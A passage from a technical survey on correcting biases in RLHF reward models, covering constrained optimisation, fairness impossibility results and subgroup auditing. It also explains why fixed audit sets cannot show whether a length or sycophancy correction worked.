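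Both versions scored higher in evaluation than ordinary PPO with weights chosen from ten trial runs. The version with negative multipliers did slightly better and remained stable when training lasted three times as long, whereas the fixed weights suited only the original duration. Raising or lowering the thresholds by 10% worsened the results.

Moskovitz and colleagues also fitted a surface to the evaluation scores as a function of both rewards. The best point on this surface differed from the pair of proxy points found for each reward separately, and training towards the joint point worked better. They attribute the difference to correlation between the rewards.

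Tuning two rewards separately can push both too far. Suppose rewards $x$ and $y$ produce an evaluation score of $x + y - \tfrac12(x^2 + y^2 + xy)$, where the $xy$ term represents a harm that both contribute to. When either reward is zero, the best value of the other is 1, which gives a score of 0.5. Setting both to 1 also gives 0.5, so the second reward adds nothing. The best joint setting is two thirds for each, which gives 0.67. Developers who tune a length correction and a flattery correction separately could overshoot in the same way.

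The evidence that correlation itself causes the shift is thin, since Moskovitz and colleagues studied one pair of rewards and did not vary how correlated they were. But *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) derives an exact link between correlation and off-target effects. For the optimal policy under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, a small increase in the multiplier on reward $j$ changes the average of reward $i$ at a rate of

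$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(r_i, r_j)}{\beta},$$

where the covariance is between the two rewards across the policy's answers to the same prompt. If the covariance is −0.2 and $\beta$ is 0.5, raising one multiplier by 0.1 lowers the other reward by about 0.04. With fixed weights, the second reward simply stays lower. With constraints, its own multiplier rises if it falls below its threshold, and training compensates.

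In the paper's experiment, a policy chose between two candidate answers to each prompt and had to raise its average helpfulness score above −0.647 while improving safety. On the training prompts, helpfulness rose from −0.887 to −0.648, just short of the target, and safety rose from −1.90 to −1.60. The two goals were therefore compatible up to about that threshold. The scores came from the same learned reward models that guided training, so they show that the constraint worked but not that people would prefer the answers.

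Constraints have their own difficulties. *L3Ms* (2024), which trains language models to meet minimum scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, found learned multipliers extremely sensitive to the learning rate and instead uses a penalty that grows steeply as a score nears its minimum. Moskovitz and colleagues' method also needs some access to the true objective to find the proxy points. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adapted that method to a single learned reward model, repeated the search several times and used the most cautious result.

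The same approach could apply to training a reward model, though none of these studies tries it. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) gives fixed weights to objectives that can be traded against one another and learned multipliers to those that must meet a minimum. For a reward model, chat accuracy could belong to the first group, and safety accuracy and a limit on length bias to the second. A drop in safety accuracy would then raise the weight on safety during training, instead of being discovered afterwards.

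If no reward model can satisfy all the constraints at once, the multipliers on the violated ones keep growing, or stay at their maximum if the method caps them. Once a developer has ruled out a badly chosen learning rate, this pattern is evidence that the constraints are incompatible. Researchers have studied incompatible fairness constraints in detail.

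## What does research on fairness constraints show about meeting several at once?

Fairness researchers study models that make decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or is released on bail. They examine whether the models' errors or favourable decisions fall unevenly on groups that differ in race, sex or age. Developers often want to meet several fairness requirements at once, as they do with debiasing objectives. Researchers have proved that some combinations are impossible, and have counted how often correcting for one attribute makes a model less fair on another.

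### Three reasonable conditions that conflict

COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool rated black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. The tool's developer replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that when two groups reoffend at different rates, a tool whose high-risk ratings are equally reliable for both will generally have unequal error rates.

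Four quantities matter. The base rate $p$ is the share of a group that reoffends. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of people rated high-risk who reoffend. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of reoffenders rated low-risk, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-reoffenders rated high-risk. Counting people shows that

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR}).$$

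Suppose two groups of 1,000 people have base rates of 0.5 and 0.2, and the tool has a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 in both.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders rated high-risk | 400 | 160 |
| Everyone rated high-risk | 500 | 200 |
| Non-reoffenders rated high-risk | 100 of 500 | 40 of 800 |
| False positive rate | 0.20 | 0.05 |

People in group A who do not reoffend are four times as likely to be rated high-risk as those in group B. Lowering group A's false positive rate to 0.05 with the same PPV would mean identifying only 20% of its reoffenders. Raising group B's false positive rate to 0.20 with the same FNR would lower its PPV to 0.5, so a high-risk rating would indicate a different chance of reoffending in each group.

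In the COMPAS data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If the positive predictive value and false negative rate were the same for both groups, this difference would make the false positive rate 1.6 times as high for black defendants. The false negative rate was actually lower for black defendants than for white defendants, which widens the gap.

In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result about three conditions for scores that are probabilities. Calibration within groups means that, in each group, 70% of the people who score 0.7 reoffend, and likewise for every other score. Balance for the positive class means that reoffenders have the same average score in both groups, and balance for the negative class means the same for non-reoffenders.

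A short calculation shows why these conditions conflict. Let $x$ be the average score of non-reoffenders and $y$ that of reoffenders. Calibration makes a group's average score equal its base rate, so $p = (1-p)x + py$, or

$$x = \frac{p}{1-p}(1-y).$$

The balance conditions require the same $x$ and $y$ in both groups, but $p/(1-p)$ is 1 in group A and 0.25 in group B. Both equations can hold only if $y = 1$ and $x = 0$, which is perfect prediction. The other exception is when the base rates are equal, because giving everyone the base rate as a score then meets all three conditions, though it doesn't distinguish between individuals.

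Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a score can meet all three conditions, even approximately, only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The result covers scores from any source, including human judges, so a better optimiser cannot remove the conflict.

### Fair on each attribute, unfair on combinations

A model can also meet every requirement its developer checks and still treat some people very differently. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, give the example of a classifier that makes a favourable decision only for black men and white women. If the four groups are equally large, the rates of favourable decisions are:

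| | Men | Women | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Average | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The averages show no difference by race or by sex, but black women and white men never get a favourable decision. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party.

They propose auditing subgroups as well as single attributes. They measure a violation by multiplying the subgroup's share of the population by the gap between its rate and the overall rate. For black women, this gives 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. A subgroup with the same gap but 1% of the population would score 0.005, so large gaps in small groups count for little.

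The number of full combinations doubles with each yes-or-no attribute, reaching 262,144 with 18, so checking them one by one becomes impractical as attributes are added. Kearns and colleagues prove that finding a violation is as hard as finding a rule that predicts labels slightly better than chance, a standard learning problem. No known method solves this quickly in every case, but ordinary learning algorithms often do well in practice. An auditor can therefore train a simple model to predict the classifier's decisions from the protected attributes. If it succeeds, the people it picks out are a subgroup the classifier treats differently.

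Training can use the same search. One algorithm, the Learner, chooses a classifier, and another, the Auditor, finds the subgroup with the worst violation. The Learner's objective then adds a penalty for that subgroup, much as a multiplier raises the weight on a violated constraint, and the two repeat. On data about crime in US communities, this approximately equalised false positive rates across all groups that a linear rule on 18 protected attributes could define. The method can't protect every conceivable subgroup, because any imperfect classifier is unfair to the set of people it misclassified, so the developer has to choose the kinds of subgroup in advance.

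Gerrymandering also happens unintentionally. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a review, cites evidence that common correction methods often pass checks on single attributes but fail on subgroups. *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (2025) compared two fairness penalties on predictions of reoffending. The penalty based on a two-way split by ethnicity left differences between subgroups, while the one covering all the protected attributes made predicted rates similar across combinations of gender and ethnicity.

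### Correcting one attribute at a time

Chen, Sarro and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes*, measured how often reducing unfairness for one protected attribute increases it for another. They tested 11 methods on five datasets covering income, reoffending, credit default and healthcare use. The protected attributes in each dataset were sex and either race or age. They trained four kinds of model and used three measures of unfairness, which gave 120 scenarios per method, and they repeated each experiment 20 times.

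Unfairness on the untargeted attribute rose in 57.5% of scenarios on average. But a correction with no effect on that attribute would also appear to raise unfairness about half the time by chance. Statistically significant rises with a large effect occurred in 29.1% of scenarios and were concentrated in certain methods. The table shows seven of them.

| Method | How it works | Any rise (%) | Large rise (%) |
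|---|---|---|---|
| Fair-SMOTE | Adds synthetic examples to balance groups | 88.3 | 63.3 |
| Reject option | Changes uncertain decisions to favour the disadvantaged group | 85.0 | 68.3 |
| Meta fair classifier | Optimises fairness on the chosen attribute | 81.7 | 69.2 |
| Prejudice remover | Penalises dependence on the attribute during training | 70.8 | 45.0 |
| Reweighting | Changes the weights of training examples | 49.2 | 2.5 |
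| MAAT | Combines a model trained for accuracy with one trained for fairness | 29.2 | 4.2 |
| Equalised odds | Adjusts decisions to even out error rates | 22.5 | 3.3 |

The prejudice remover most resembles the penalties in reward model training, and it caused a large rise in almost half of its scenarios.

The reject option can cause this harm because uncertain decisions often concern people who are privileged on one attribute and disadvantaged on the other. In a hypothetical case where the four groups defined by sex and race are equally large, correcting for sex leads to more favourable decisions for white women and fewer for non-white men.

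| Favourable decisions (%) | Before | After correcting for sex |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 50 | 50 |
| Non-white men | 40 | 30 |
| White women | 30 | 40 |
| Non-white women | 20 | 20 |
| Gap between men and women | 20 | 10 |
| Gap between white and non-white people | 10 | 20 |
| Largest gap between two subgroups | 30 | 30 |

The correction halves the gap by sex, doubles the gap by race and does nothing for non-white women.

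Chen and colleagues expected less harm when the two attributes were more positively correlated. Their results are consistent with this, with a rank correlation of −0.64 between harm and attribute correlation across ten tasks. They also agree with the linear model of reward biases, in which correcting one bias raises another only if the features are negatively correlated. But the evidence is limited, because the ten tasks come from five datasets and the correlations between attributes range only from −0.07 to 0.10. Two healthcare datasets have almost identical correlations, yet harm occurred in about 69% of scenarios on one and 50% on the other.

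Correcting both attributes together worked well with some methods. The largest gap between subgroups shrank in 98.3% of scenarios with MAAT and 90.0% with reweighting, but in only 6.7% with the reject option. Average accuracy loss was similar for one attribute (2.1%) and two (2.4%), but the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell by 0.8% with one attribute and 1.7% with two. Most of the extra F1 loss came from the prejudice remover, whose average loss grew from 3.4% to 10.4%. Accuracy may not reflect a loss in F1 when one outcome is rare. In one healthcare dataset, a model that never predicted high use would be 83% accurate.

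Later work suggests side effects are avoidable. In *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical*, Xiao, Xue and colleagues (2025) tested seven methods, including two of their own. Fair-SMOTE and FairGenerate, which both add synthetic examples, raised bias on the untargeted attribute by 38 to 111%, depending on the measure. The other five changed it by less than 4%. Xiao and colleagues argue that synthetic examples disturb correlations among all the features, whereas their own methods change only the recorded attribute of selected people.

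However, these figures are averages, so rises and falls can cancel out. FairMask changed the average by less than 4%, but it caused a large rise in 18.3% of scenarios in the study by Chen and colleagues.

Corrections can also move benefits between groups. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) found, across 44 tasks, that gains for disadvantaged groups usually came with losses for privileged ones. Part of this conflict came from how developers applied the method, because applying a correction only to the disadvantaged groups avoided those losses, though it slightly increased the total number of favourable decisions.

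Combining debiasing methods also has unpredictable effects. *FairSelect* (2026) tested corrections to a stroke-risk model's data, training and final decisions, separately and together. Some combinations improved both fairness and accuracy, while others had no effect or made things worse.

### Social biases in language models

Evidence from language models is closer to the reward model setting but harder to interpret. In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) applied four debiasing techniques to ten models, each time targeting stereotypes about race, religion, gender or profession. Their main score improved significantly for the targeted category in 20.6% of cases and worsened significantly for other categories in 31.5% of tests.

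That score multiplies a model's coherence by a measure of how evenly it chooses between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences. A model with a coherence of 90 that prefers the stereotype 60% of the time scores 72. If its coherence drops to 85 and its bias stays the same, it scores 68. Three of the four techniques reduced the targeted stereotype in fewer than half of their runs. Many of the losses may therefore come from failed edits that damaged the model generally, rather than from one bias replacing another.

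Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, used DPO to train three language models on questions about gender, then tested them on nine other attributes. Half the questions gave too little information to answer. For example, one stated only the sex of two preschool teachers and asked which was good, so the right answer was "not answerable". Overall accuracy rose on every attribute in every model. But on unanswerable questions about physical appearance, accuracy fell by 11.0, 14.3 and 2.4 points in the three models.

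The average did not show this loss because accuracy on answerable questions about appearance rose by 9 to 25 points. Training may have made the models more likely to pick a person, which helps only when the text supports an answer. But most of the spillover to untargeted attributes was favourable. Of the 27 results for these attributes on unanswerable questions, 14 were significant gains and 5 were significant losses. The study had no comparison run on unrelated questions in the same format, so the gender content may not have caused the gains or the losses.

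### Fair allocation of reward

*Towards Reward Fairness in RLHF* (Ouyang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies fairness ideas directly to reward models. It treats reward as a resource to share out, using a measure from research on computer networks. Length bias is then an unfair allocation between long and short answers, and category bias is an unfair allocation between kinds of prompt. The method does not need a list of biases.

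Let $a_i$ be the chosen answer's lead over the rejected one in training pair $i$. The version behind the main policy results measures fairness as

$$F(a) = \frac{\left(\sum_i a_i\right)^2}{\sum_i a_i^2}.$$

With two pairs, $F$ is 2 if the leads are equal and 1.6 if they are 3 and 1. The additive method rewards equal leads by subtracting $\alpha F$ from the preference loss. A second method multiplies the preference loss by $F^{\gamma}$. Because that loss is positive, this encourages equal leads only if $\gamma$ is negative.

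Equal leads are a questionable goal. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a pair on which 95% of annotators agree should have a lead of 2.94, and one on which 60% agree should have a lead of 0.41. The fairness term pushes these leads closer together, even though the difference between them reflects how much annotators agree.

The formula also does not address the problem that motivates it. On a dataset of judgements about helpfulness and harmlessness, an ordinary reward model gave chosen answers an average score of −1.39 on helpfulness prompts and −4.15 on harmlessness prompts. Ouyang and colleagues argue that this gap makes a policy neglect harmlessness. But chosen answers' average leads over rejected ones, 0.87 and 1.08, were already similar, and adding a constant to every score on harmlessness prompts would close the gap without changing $F$. It would not change the optimal policy either, because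 the constant cancels when answers to the same prompt are compared.

Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models with both methods. The score distributions for the two kinds of prompt moved closer together, as did those for more and less stereotypical sentences. Accuracy hardly changed, except that the multiplicative method lowered it on Chat Hard.

| Accuracy (%) | Ordinary | Additive | Multiplicative |
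|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench Chat | 93.0 | 94.4 | 94.4 |
| RewardBench Chat Hard | 57.0 | 57.0 | 53.3 |
| RewardBench Reasoning | 85.0 | 83.9 | 85.5 |
| RewardBench Safety | 77.4 | 78.2 | 76.8 |
| Helpfulness pairs | 74.4 | 73.5 | 74.3 |
| Harmlessness pairs | 73.2 | 73.6 | 73.6 |

They also added the fairness terms to DPO, which has an implicit reward. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the length-controlled win rate of a Llama 3 policy rose from 16.7% to 20.5% with the additive method and 21.1% with the multiplicative one. A DPO variant that corrects only for length reached 20.9%, so the fairness terms had little advantage on that measure. They had a larger advantage on the ordinary win rate, which was 15.7% with the additive method and 17.0% with the multiplicative one, compared with 11.2% for the length-only variant. Increasing $\alpha$ improved results at first and then worsened them.

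The experiments cover category, length and social bias, but they mostly compare plots of score distributions. They don't measure how often each bias makes the reward model pick a worse answer, so one bias could have grown undetected while another shrank.

### How far the analogy goes

The impossibility theorems concern groups with different base rates and definitions of fairness that equalise different quantities, so they don't show that corrections for several reward model biases must conflict. A score that depended only on quality would achieve the aim of every debiasing objective at once.

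A similar conflict can arise if a developer uses a reward model as a pass-or-fail filter and treats long and short answers as groups. Suppose half of the long answers are good but only 20% of the short ones are. Suppose also that, at each length, 80% of good answers pass and 80% of the answers that pass are good. The filter then passes 20% of bad long answers but only 5% of bad short ones. An auditor who compared these error rates would find a length bias, while one who compared the share of passing answers that are good would find none. Equalising the error rates would either make a pass less reliable for short answers or cause the filter to reject many more good long ones.

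Fairness constraints and reward model corrections also have different purposes. A society may accept less accurate decisions in return for equal treatment, but a developer corrects a reward model so that it judges quality better, so a length correction that lowers true quality has failed.

The lesson about unmeasured combinations carries over more directly. Suppose four kinds of answer are equally good, but a reward model gives them these bonuses:

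| | Confident | Hedged | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Short | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Average | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the four kinds are equally common, the score has no correlation with length or confidence, so a penalty on each correlation would be zero. If a policy starts by giving each kind equally often and is trained with $\beta = 1$, long confident answers and short hedged ones each rise from 25% to 44%, and the other two kinds fall to 6% each. Half of the answers are still long and half are still confident, so measuring either feature alone would show no change.

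None of the studies of joint corrections described earlier reported measurements of bias for combinations such as long, confident answers, so we don't know whether real reward models have biases like this. The subgroup audit would work here with answer features in place of protected attributes. But five yes-or-no features make 32 combinations, and a developer who searches them all on a small audit set will find some that look biased by chance.

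## How can interference be detected and measured?

Developers usually check a correction on a fixed audit set such as RewardBench. They count it as a success if accuracy has held up and scores no longer rise with answer length. This check is quick, but a policy trained on the corrected scores will write different answers from those in the audit set. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no check of this kind can reliably distinguish a successful correction from a failed one.

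### What a fixed audit set can't show

Their theorem covers every measure that depends only on the contents of the audit set: the original scores, the corrected scores, the features of each answer and even each answer's true quality, which no real benchmark has. Such measures include accuracy, win rates, correlations with length and RM-Bench's comparisons across styles. The theorem states that, for any KL penalty strength $\beta$, there are four reference policies for which every such measure has the same value, although the correction has a different outcome with each.

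The proof uses the earlier linear model, in which the score is the sum of length, confidence and quality. Only quality counts towards the true reward, and the correction subtracts length. In the audit set, the three features are uncorrelated. The four reference policies differ only in how length correlates with confidence and quality in their own answers. The table uses $\beta = 4$, and each arrow runs from the policy trained on the original score to the one trained on the corrected score. For policy C, the proof allows any correlation between length and quality from 0 to 0.5, and the table uses 0.3.

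| Reference policy | Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Average confidence | True reward | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.5 | 0.250 → 0.250 | 0.125 → 0.250 | Success |
| B | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.375 → 0.250 | 0.125 → 0.250 | Success with redirection |
| C | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.375 → 0.250 | 0.325 → 0.250 | Harmful substitution |
| D | 0 | 0.5 | 0.250 → 0.250 | 0.375 → 0.250 | Overcorrection |

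The corrected policies all have the same confidence and true reward. The outcomes differ because the uncorrected policies differ. A developer who tests only the corrected policy therefore can't use these two measures to tell the four cases apart either.

Changing the reference policy doesn't change the audit set, so every measure computed on that set stays the same. But the effect of the correction depends on correlations in the policy's answers, so it can change when the policy does. Adding a sycophancy subset to the benchmark, or more wrong answers per prompt, doesn't solve this problem.

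The theorem shows that such policies can exist, but not that developers often meet them. If most real policies have similar correlations between length and quality, a good audit result might still be a decent guide, but whether they do is an empirical question.

Accuracy also does not reflect changes in the size of the scores, which alter the policy even when every ranking stays the same. Lamparth and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the standard deviation of the scores on a fixed set of answers before and after a correction.

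### Measuring the optimised policies

A companion theorem gives a set of measurements that is enough to classify the outcome of a correction. The developer trains one policy on the original scores and one on the corrected scores, then compares their true reward and their average value on each spurious feature on a list. If no untargeted feature on the list changes, the correction succeeded when true reward rises and overcorrected when it falls. If an untargeted feature changes, the result is success with redirection when true reward rises and bias substitution when it doesn't.

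This nearly restates how Lamparth and colleagues define the outcomes, since their definitions use the same averages. In practice, it serves as a list of what to measure. The rules also work for policies trained with DPO, because applying them requires only the two policies, not an explicit reward model.

The theorem rests on three assumptions:

- Scores and features stay within finite bounds on the answers that the reference policy can write. The bell curves in the proof have no bounds, so the researchers cut off extreme values and show that the four outcomes survive.
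- No feature on the list is an exact combination of the others.
- For almost any answer in the audit set, some other possible answer to the same prompt differs in one feature and matches it on the rest.

The last assumption often fails for features that are counts, such as the number of exclamation marks. A three-word answer has little room for twenty of them, so the number can't vary freely at a fixed length. Lamparth and colleagues accept this and treat the division into spurious and useful features as an approximation.

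In practice, the guarantee covers only the features on the list, so a developer can claim at most that no substitution occurred among them. True reward has to be measured through a proxy, and a poorly chosen proxy can hide the damage. In the GRPO experiment described earlier, multiple-choice accuracy stayed level while accuracy on open questions fell by 15 points. Feature averages can also stay the same while combinations of features change, as in the earlier example where long confident answers and short hedged ones both became more common.

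With finite samples, no average stays exactly the same. Lamparth and colleagues count a change only if it exceeds a noise band, by default about two standard errors on each side. They deliberately don't adjust the band for the number of features, because they would rather flag too many shifts than miss one. This makes false alarms likely on a long list. With ten independent features and a 5% error rate for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%.

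### When the audit answers come from the policy

The impossibility result depends on the audit set differing from the reference policy's own answers. If the developer samples the audit answers from that policy and knows $\beta$, they can estimate how the optimised policy would behave without having to train it. They do this by weighting each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$, as in the formula for the optimal policy, and rescaling the weights to sum to 1 for each prompt.

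Suppose the policy gives three answers to a prompt, with lengths of 100, 200 and 300 words and scores of 0, 1 and 2. With $\beta = 1$, the weights are 9%, 24% and 67%, so the optimised policy's answers should average about 258 words. If a correction subtracts 0.5 points per 100 words, the weights become 19%, 31% and 51%, and the average falls to 232 words. The same weights give estimates for confidence, refusals or correctness, if these have been measured on each answer.

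The shortcut becomes unreliable under strong optimisation. With $\beta = 0.1$ and the original scores, the longest answer gets more than 99.99% of the weight, so the estimate depends almost entirely on a single sample. The shortcut also misses answers that the reference policy almost never writes, and these may be the ones that exploit the reward model. Lamparth and colleagues recommend best-of-N selection or a short reinforcement learning run instead.

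### A length correction that passed its audit

The fitted length curve from *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* shows how an audit can mislead. The method treats each score as the true reward plus a bonus that depends only on length. The simplest version estimates the bonus for a 500-character answer by averaging the scores of answers of about that length, then subtracts this average from the answer's score. A more robust version fits a straight line to the scores around each length, giving more weight to answers of similar length and less to outliers.

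The subtraction is right only if true quality is, on average, unrelated to length. If longer answers really are better, the curve includes their extra quality and the correction removes it.

In the original results, the 3.11-point average gain on RewardBench came from a variant that deducts 0.001 points per character before fitting the curve. Lamparth and colleagues report that the curve alone gained 2.93 points. With the variant, four of the 33 reward models lost accuracy, by about a point at worst. The curve also cut the average size of the correlation between score and length across the 33 models from 0.293 to 0.023.

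That last figure is weak evidence, because the researchers measured the correlation on the same 5,970 answers they had used to fit the curve. The accuracy gain is stronger evidence, since the fit doesn't use the labels. The researchers also trained policies with DPO on preference pairs chosen with corrected scores. Compared with using uncorrected scores, this raised the length-controlled win rate by about 9.5 points for policies based on Llama 3 8B and about 7 points for those based on Gemma 2 9B.

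The difficulty is that the curve pools answers to different prompts, whereas best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning compare answers to the same prompt. Suppose a reward model has no length bias at all when it compares answers to one prompt:

| Prompt | Length (words) | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple question | 100 | 1 | 2.2 |
| Simple question | 200 | 1 | 1.4 |
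| Request for a tutorial | 300 | 3 | 2.6 |
| Request for a tutorial | 400 | 3 | 1.8 |

Tutorials get longer answers and higher scores, so a straight line fitted to all four answers rises by 0.8 points per 100 words. Subtracting the line (and adding back the average score of 2) brings the pooled correlation between length and score to exactly zero. But the shorter answer to each prompt now scores 0.8 points higher, so the correction has created a bias towards shorter answers. If harder prompts drew longer answers and lower scores, the line would slope downwards and subtracting it would create a bias towards longer answers.

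Lamparth and colleagues tested the curve on five reward models. They drew 64 answers per prompt from a small Llama model and had each reward model pick the best one. They fitted the curve on some prompts and tested it on 512 others from AlpacaEval, which has general instructions, and 807 from GSM8K. On AlpacaEval, the average size of the pooled correlation fell from 0.316 to 0.037. The table shows the average correlation between score and length among answers to the same prompt. The win rate compares the answers picked with and without the correction, so 50% means no difference.

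| Reward model | Within-prompt correlation, AlpacaEval | Length-controlled win rate, AlpacaEval (%) | Within-prompt correlation, GSM8K | Accuracy of picks, GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | +0.168 → +0.048 | 50.4 | +0.297 → +0.015 | 32.8 → 32.3 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 → −0.099 | 48.7 | +0.030 → +0.146 | 71.5 → 67.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | +0.134 → −0.065 | 50.1 | +0.022 → +0.112 | 68.3 → 68.3 |
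| Skywork-Qwen-8B | +0.065 → −0.138 | 48.2 | −0.005 → +0.134 | 71.9 → 71.3 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | +0.088 → −0.228 | 51.2 | −0.024 → +0.074 | 65.8 → 66.2 |

The correction worked as intended for the oldest model, which had the strongest length bias. The four newer models all ended up favouring shorter answers on AlpacaEval and longer ones on GSM8K. One would expect this pattern if tutorial-like prompts dominate the pooled trend on AlpacaEval and hard problems dominate it on GSM8K, but the researchers didn't test this explanation.

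The chosen answers were harmed less than the change in the correlations might suggest. Every win rate is within 2 points of 50%, and only one reward model lost much accuracy on GSM8K, where it got 29 more of its 807 picks wrong. The length-controlled win rate still depends partly on length. Yuan and colleagues (2025) moved one model's rate between 23% and 29% by asking it for longer or shorter answers.

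The researchers ran the same test on direction nulling, the edit by Fein and colleagues that removes a length direction from a reward model's activations. It reduced the average size of the within-prompt correlation from 0.103 to 0.035 on AlpacaEval and from 0.076 to 0.007 on GSM8K. This is unsurprising because the direction comes from comparing long and short answers to the same prompt. The picks also improved on AlpacaEval for four of the five models. But for the AllenAI model, the win rate dropped to 46.2% even though the within-prompt correlation fell almost to zero, so passing a within-prompt audit doesn't guarantee better picks either.

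The comparison may be slightly biased against the curve. Fein and Lamparth worked on both the nulling method and the re-test, and the re-test used one untuned setting of the curve for every model, although the curve's inventors had done the same. Subtracting each prompt's average length and score before fitting might fix much of the problem, but nobody has reported trying it. The re-test measured only length, so its results don't show whether the failures were substitution or overcorrection.

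### What 30 papers measured

Lamparth and colleagues sorted the 30 published works in their survey by the evidence each one gives about the policy:

| Evidence | Works |
|---|---|
| True reward fell in at least one setting | 5 |
| True reward rose, but too few untargeted features were measured to rule out substitution | 12 |
| No separate measurement of the correction's effect on true reward | 13 |

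For two of the five failures, the fitted length curve and direction nulling, the original papers reported gains, and the evidence of harm comes from the re-test. A third is the length penalty that Park and colleagues (2024) added to DPO. At one setting of $\beta$, it lowered the win rate on a summarisation task from about 56% to 45%. Park and colleagues described the drop as not statistically significant, but Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it is significant. Neither calculation includes the variation between training runs, because each setting was run only once.

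The survey doesn't show that the other 25 corrections failed. Its standard is strict, requiring results for a stated list of untargeted features, and most of these papers came out before anyone had proposed it. The literature therefore doesn't establish how common substitution is.

Attempts to replicate ODIN, one of the better-supported corrections, show why a single favourable result isn't enough. ODIN splits the reward into a length head and a quality head, and in its original paper it produced better policies than a standard reward model. When Bu and colleagues reimplemented it on other preference data, its policy won 28% of comparisons with the uncorrected policy and lost 31%. Kim and colleagues (2026) found a length-controlled win rate of 12.2% for ODIN, compared with 19.0% for the uncorrected policy. But their ODIN policy also did worse than the model it started from, so the training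 run may simply have failed.

### Do benchmark scores predict policy quality?

Wen, Lou and colleagues ran the most systematic test in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024). They trained ten reward models on the same preference data, flipping a different share of the labels for each. They treated each model in turn as the true reward and the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they optimised one policy against the proxy and another against the true reward, then divided the proxy-trained policy's gain in true reward by the other policy's gain. For example, if the proxy-trained policy gains 1.5 points of true reward and the other gains 2.0, the ratio is 0.75.

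The copies' accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with this ratio under best-of-N selection and 0.61 under PPO. So accuracy helps predict the policy's results, but reward models with similar accuracy still led to quite different ones. This is a problem for detecting interference, which may lower scores by only a few points.

Results by category were less reliable. Accuracy on mathematics prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with the outcome on mathematics under best-of-N selection, but only 0.15 under PPO. For safety, the correlations were 0.69 and 0.53. Wen and colleagues suggest that different kinds of prompt influence one another during PPO, which updates a single policy on all of them. A drop in benchmark accuracy in one category therefore may not show up in the policy's behaviour in that category.

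One of their findings seems to contradict the advice to use the policy's own answers. Replacing RewardBench's answers with ones sampled from the policy's starting model lowered the correlation under best-of-N selection from 0.75 to 0.64 and raised it only slightly under PPO, from 0.61 to 0.65. But these answers predated optimisation, and the researchers used them to measure accuracy, not shifts in features. Flipping labels at random also makes reward models noisier without giving them different biases, whereas a debiasing correction changes which features a model rewards. Accuracy may therefore predict a correction's effects less well than it did here.

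*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) also warns that benchmark accuracy can mislead when the policy's answers differ substantially from the benchmark's. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that top models' RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the performance of policies trained on those models. According to Lamparth and colleagues' summary, Ivison and colleagues (2024) trained policies with four reward models. The one with the highest RewardBench score, 79.8, produced the worst policy on average, and one that scored 73.6 produced the best. But the four policies' averages were within 1.2 points of each other, and each came from a single run.

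Malik and colleagues designed RewardBench 2 partly to predict performance better, and its scores correlate strongly with results under best-of-N selection. For reinforcement learning, they found that a high-scoring reward model can lead to much worse results if its base model comes from a different lineage than the policy. This fits the theorem, in which the outcome depends on the reference policy. It could also have a simpler cause, such as the reward model judging unfamiliar answers less accurately.

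### A study that would measure interference

To measure an interaction, a study needs every combination of two corrections. Let $Y_{10}$ be a result with only the length correction, $Y_{01}$ with only the sycophancy correction, $Y_{11}$ with both and $Y_{00}$ with neither. The interaction is

$$(Y_{11} - Y_{10}) - (Y_{01} - Y_{00}).$$

This formula rearranges the one from the first section to compare the effect of the sycophancy correction with and without the length correction. In that section's example, the sycophancy correction lowered safety accuracy by 2 points on its own and by 6 points when added to the length correction, so the interaction was −4.

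Each combination needs several training seeds, since two runs of the same recipe can differ by more than the effect being measured. Using the same set of seeds for all four combinations removes some of this variation, because models trained with the same seed share starting weights and data order.

The study should also vary the strength of each correction. Lamparth and colleagues propose this as a way to find out why a correction lowered true reward. The table shows two hypothetical corrections that do equal damage at full strength.

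| Strength of correction | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True quality, correction X | 60 | 62 | 63 | 61 | 57 |
| True quality, correction Y | 60 | 59 | 58.5 | 58 | 57 |

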